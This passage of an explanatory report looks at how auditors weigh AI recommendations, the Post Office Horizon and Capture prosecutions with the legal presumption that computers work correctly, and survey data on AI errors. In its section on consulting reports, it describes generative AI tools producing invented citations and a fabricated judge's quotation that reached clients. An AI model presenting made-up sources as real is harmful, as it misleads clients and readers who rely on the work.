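An older experiment with actual jurors is the most relevant to an auditor deciding whether to follow or override a recommendation, though it used a decision aid instead of AI. When the aid was highly reliable, jurors held an auditor who overrode it more responsible for the failed audit than one who had not used it, and an auditor who followed it less responsible.

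Suppose a jury would find the auditor liable 40% of the time if she followed a wrong recommendation, and 60% of the time if she overruled a right one. The damages are the same in both cases. If q is her estimate of the chance that the system is right, following it carries less legal risk when

(1 − q) × 0.4 < q × 0.6

which is true whenever q is above 40%. If she thinks the system has a 45% chance of being right, her evidence favours overruling it. But she would have a 27% chance of an adverse verdict if she overruled it and only 22% if she followed it. The fear of being blamed for an override could therefore lead her to accept a figure that she thinks is probably wrong.

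An auditor's legal risk in overruling the system depends on the direction of its advice, because investors mostly sue over profits that were too high. If the system flags a bank's allowance as too low and the auditor overrules it, investors' lawyers may later find the warning in her file. If the system rates the low allowance as adequate but she insists on a higher one, she is unlikely to face an investor lawsuit even if she is wrong. An auditor who cared only about lawsuits would therefore follow the system's warnings but give little weight to its findings that an allowance is adequate, and the accounts would tend to understate profit.

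Fear of juries doesn't easily explain why the seniors at Heartland National discounted the AI system's warning, unless they expected jurors to distrust AI as well.

An audit firm has an incentive not to run its AI system on difficult estimates, because doing so could create a record of ignored warnings. Not running it might protect the firm but would leave more errors in the accounts. It would be better for auditors to record their reasons when they overrule the system. That wouldn't guarantee a favourable verdict, but it would give the firm some evidence that the auditor had considered the warning. Following the system isn't a complete defence either, since regulators hold auditors responsible whatever tools they use.

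### Horizon: from a shortfall to a prosecution

The best-documented case of harm from a wrong accounting figure involved Horizon, an accounting and stocktaking system that did not use AI. The technology company Fujitsu supplied it, and the Post Office introduced it in its British branches from 1999. Subpostmasters, who ran branches under contract with the Post Office, entered sales and payments, and Horizon calculated how much cash the branch should have.

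Suppose Horizon calculated that a branch should hold £12,000 and the subpostmaster counted £9,500. The £2,500 shortfall could have come from theft, a miscount or a software fault, but the Post Office generally treated it as the subpostmaster's debt. She could pay the money herself or agree to repay it later. Like the employee whose screen has only an "approve" button, she had no way to dispute the figure in the system.

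If she declared £12,000 in cash so that the branch could keep trading, she risked being charged with false accounting as well as theft. In England and Wales, the Post Office investigated and prosecuted many of these cases itself. The organisation that claimed the debt therefore also decided whether to prosecute the debtor, without anything like the segregation of duties in a finance department.

Narinder Aujla ran a Post Office branch in Dudley using Capture, the software that some branches used before Horizon. The Criminal Cases Review Commission's *Third Post Office ‘Capture’ conviction referred by CCRC* reports that he began to see discrepancies about a year after he started using it. He covered the small ones with his own money. When they grew too large for that, the Post Office's helpline told him to roll them over to the next week, and the total rose each time he did.

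Auditors told him in autumn 1996 that £10,000 was missing. He said he didn't know why. A jury convicted him of five counts of theft in March 1998, and the judge sentenced him to four months in prison. After his release, he repaid the £10,000 in instalments. The commission that investigates possible miscarriages of justice referred his conviction to the Court of Appeal in November 2026.

### The presumption that the computer was right

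Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who used a computer record as evidence to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. According to the Law Gazette, the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, concluded that the section served "no useful purpose". Parliament repealed it, and courts in England and Wales have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

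The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that a defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may have been faulty. The side relying on the record must then prove that the software was working. Showing a possible fault was hard for subpostmasters, who had no ready way to examine Fujitsu's records of known faults. An article in Computer Weekly describes how they had to explain Horizon's problems to a jury when they could point only to the shortfalls, which the prosecution was using as evidence of theft.

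Even a very reliable system gives weak evidence about an individual shortfall. Suppose 14,000 branches balance their books every week, and the software produces a false shortfall once in every 10,000 balances. It is right 99.99% of the time but produces about 73 false shortfalls a year. If thefts also cause 73 shortfalls a year, a given shortfall is equally likely to come from a software error or a theft. A court that hears only that the system is 99.99% accurate could easily think theft almost certain.

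However, the presumption doesn't explain every conviction. Aujla and Patricia Owen, another Capture user, were both convicted while section 69 was still in force. In 1997 a computing consultancy reported several faults in Capture to Owen's solicitors, and the following year a court convicted her of stealing £6,000. Requiring proof that a computer was working helps only if somebody enforces the rule and tests the proof.

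### What the inquiry has found

In 2019 the High Court found that faults in Horizon had caused shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could change branch records without the subpostmaster's knowledge. Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, chairs the public inquiry that followed. *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) summarises the first volume of his report, which covers compensation and the effects on victims and includes first-person accounts from 17 people.

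About 1,000 people were wrongly convicted between 1999 and 2015, according to *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* (Payne, 2025). About 236 went to prison, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*. Williams found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what they suffered. A further ten had attempted suicide.

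He also found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors. The Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". The case is therefore hard to describe simply as automation bias, because although some investigators may have believed the figures, the organisation had information that should have made it doubt them.

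*Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (Williams, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the other five volumes, which will cover the system's history from its creation onwards, were still some months away. Williams must warn people he intends to criticise and consider their replies before he publishes, so his full findings about who knew what are still to come.

### Authority without trust

Horizon is strong evidence that people can follow an accounting system's output without trusting it. Many subpostmasters thought the figures were wrong but paid anyway, because the Post Office treated the figures as debts under its contracts and courts accepted them as evidence.

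The case also shows that formal authority over a ledger can have effects well beyond bookkeeping. The Post Office decided to treat Horizon's shortfalls as proof of loss, and prosecutors decided to treat an unexplained loss as theft. A calculation in a branch could then largely determine the result of a trial, although nobody had given Horizon the right to convict anyone. Each decision might look reasonable to someone who assumed that the previous step was sound.

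Horizon did not learn from data or estimate anything uncertain, so it can't show how often AI accounting systems make mistakes or how readily accountants accept them. Its worst consequences came from decisions by people who could have investigated. A company that gave its staff a fair way to dispute an AI system's output would avoid much of what went wrong. Disputes could be harder with an AI system, though, if nobody could reproduce the entry. Engineers can often trace a fault in fixed-rule software by entering the same transactions again, but a language model may give a different answer the second time.

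### Redress and reform by late 2026

In May 2024 the government introduced legislation to overturn about 900 Horizon convictions at once, but it did not cover Capture. Flinders, in *UK government risks ‘perpetuating’ Post Office injustice through response to Capture appeals*, reports that peers knew of 29 people prosecuted over Capture shortfalls. These people have to ask the commission to review their cases one by one, and few can have kept documents for more than 25 years.

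The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* says that the Horizon schemes had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 claimants by 30 September 2026. That is an average of just under £124,000 each. The schemes had settled 87% of the claims received. In November, an independent review became available to subpostmasters who think a fixed-sum offer undervalued their losses. The scheme for people with overturned convictions will stop taking new claims on 31 July 2027.

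Subpostmasters often had to explain a shortfall as soon as an auditor found it, but holding the decision-makers to account is taking much longer. Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* reports that, as of May 2026, police said they had interviewed 13 of 53 people of interest under caution. They hoped to send files to prosecutors by early 2028 but warned that the work could take up to five years longer without more staff. By the end of November, they were focusing on 15 suspects, according to headlines in NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*. Fujitsu's financial contribution was still outstanding that month.

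The presumption about computers also remained in place after the scandal. The government asked for evidence on reform in January 2025, but its consultation page still had no response in September 2026. An amendment in the UK Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill* papers proposed bringing back section 69. In February 2026 a minister said that work was under way to bring the matter to a "logical conclusion" (GRIP, *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*). In a debate on 10 March, a peer complained that the presumption was still in place (Hansard, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

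The government suggests that any reform should cover evidence that software generates, including the output of AI and accounting programs, but not material that a device merely records, such as emails and photographs. That boundary seems sensible, but the old test in section 69 would still be awkward for AI because it asked whether the computer was "operating properly". A model that codes 98% of invoices correctly may be operating as its developer intended when it gets the other 2% wrong. A court would need to know how often the system is wrong on entries like the disputed one, but neither section 69 nor the present rule has required anyone to show this.

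### Reports with invented references

In October 2025 Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of its fee for a report that contained invented references. Australia's employment department had commissioned the report to review the rules and computer system it used to penalise jobseekers who did not meet their obligations. The work was advisory, not bookkeeping or audit.

Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, noticed errors in Deloitte's report after the department published it. One reference credited his colleague with a book Rudge had never heard of. Raconteur describes three fabricated citations and a fabricated quotation from a judge. Deloitte refunded only the final instalment of the contract. Raconteur gives the refund as A$440,000, which was roughly the price of the whole contract. The corrected version omitted the false references and included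 a disclosure that the team had used a generative AI tool. The department said the recommendations had not changed.

If the recommendations were the same without the references, the references had not been supporting them. A client who checked only whether the conclusions seemed sensible would have had no reason to look for the errors.

Raconteur describes two other cases in Canada. Deloitte wrote a C$1.6 million health workforce plan for Newfoundland and Labrador that contained at least four citations to sources that don't exist. In a 2025 EY Canada report on fraud in loyalty programmes, 16 of the 27 citations were to nonexistent sources, and the sources for another four may not exist online. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text, found the EY errors in 2026. EY withdrew the report, which it said was not connected to work for any client.

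Outsiders could find these mistakes because anyone can search for a book or an article. They couldn't check a default rate in a bank's accounts that way, because the loan files are private. The public cases therefore probably overrepresent errors that are easy to find from outside. They are also weak evidence of how often accountants misuse AI, since three reports are a tiny fraction of what these firms produce.

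Deloitte returned money to a client that could demand it, whereas subpostmasters in the Horizon case first had to pay the Post Office and then spend years proving that they owed it nothing. A powerful client can make an adviser bear the consequences of a wrong output, but an individual who has signed a contract with a much larger organisation may have to bear them herself.

### How many executives report errors that got out

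Workiva's *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* (August 2026) gives the most direct figure on how often AI errors get past a company's checks. Of the 847 top executives surveyed, 26% said that internal audits had detected AI errors that reached "external audiences or board members". The full survey covered 2,272 finance, risk and sustainability professionals. Workiva sells financial reporting software, so it gains if companies worry about such errors.

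The wording covers errors that never left the company, because a board is part of it. An executive whose board received a wrong forecast and corrected it the same day would count towards the 26%, as would one whose company published a wrong profit figure. The result therefore doesn't mean that a quarter of executives had seen AI errors reach investors. It is a share of executives, not of companies or financial reports, and it doesn't measure the size of the errors. But it counts only errors that an internal audit found, so companies that didn't look would report none.

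News reports disagree about what Workiva's survey found. In *Executives trust AI despite errors, Workiva survey finds*, Lagonsin (2026) reported that the audits had caught the errors before they reached outsiders or the board, but Workiva said the opposite. FM magazine's *AI errors and poor data quality fuel investor scrutiny* follows Workiva's version and dates the survey to May.

In the same survey, 84% of executives were at least somewhat confident in AI output that no person had reviewed. Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* reports that 45% were very confident and 39% somewhat confident, and says this confidence is probably false. Since 84% and 26% add up to 110%, at least 10% of the executives must have been confident despite knowing of an error that got out. Their confidence may still be reasonable, because a good system can make one error among thousands of correct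 figures. But only 11% thought their data was good enough for AI, which is harder to reconcile with so much confidence in unreviewed output.

Workiva also surveyed 367 institutional investors and found that 89% were concerned about the accuracy of AI in company disclosures. FM magazine reports that 47% look for AI errors in them. These are stated attitudes, so they don't show whether investors would sell shares or demand a higher return after finding an error.

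Restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, are firmer evidence of serious errors. Researchers who used employees' résumés to measure investment in AI at the 36 largest audit firms found that more investment was associated with fewer restatements. The investment was in the auditors' own AI, and most of it came before firms had language models. The result suggests that AI can help auditors find errors, but it isn't evidence of how many errors their clients' AI systems now make.
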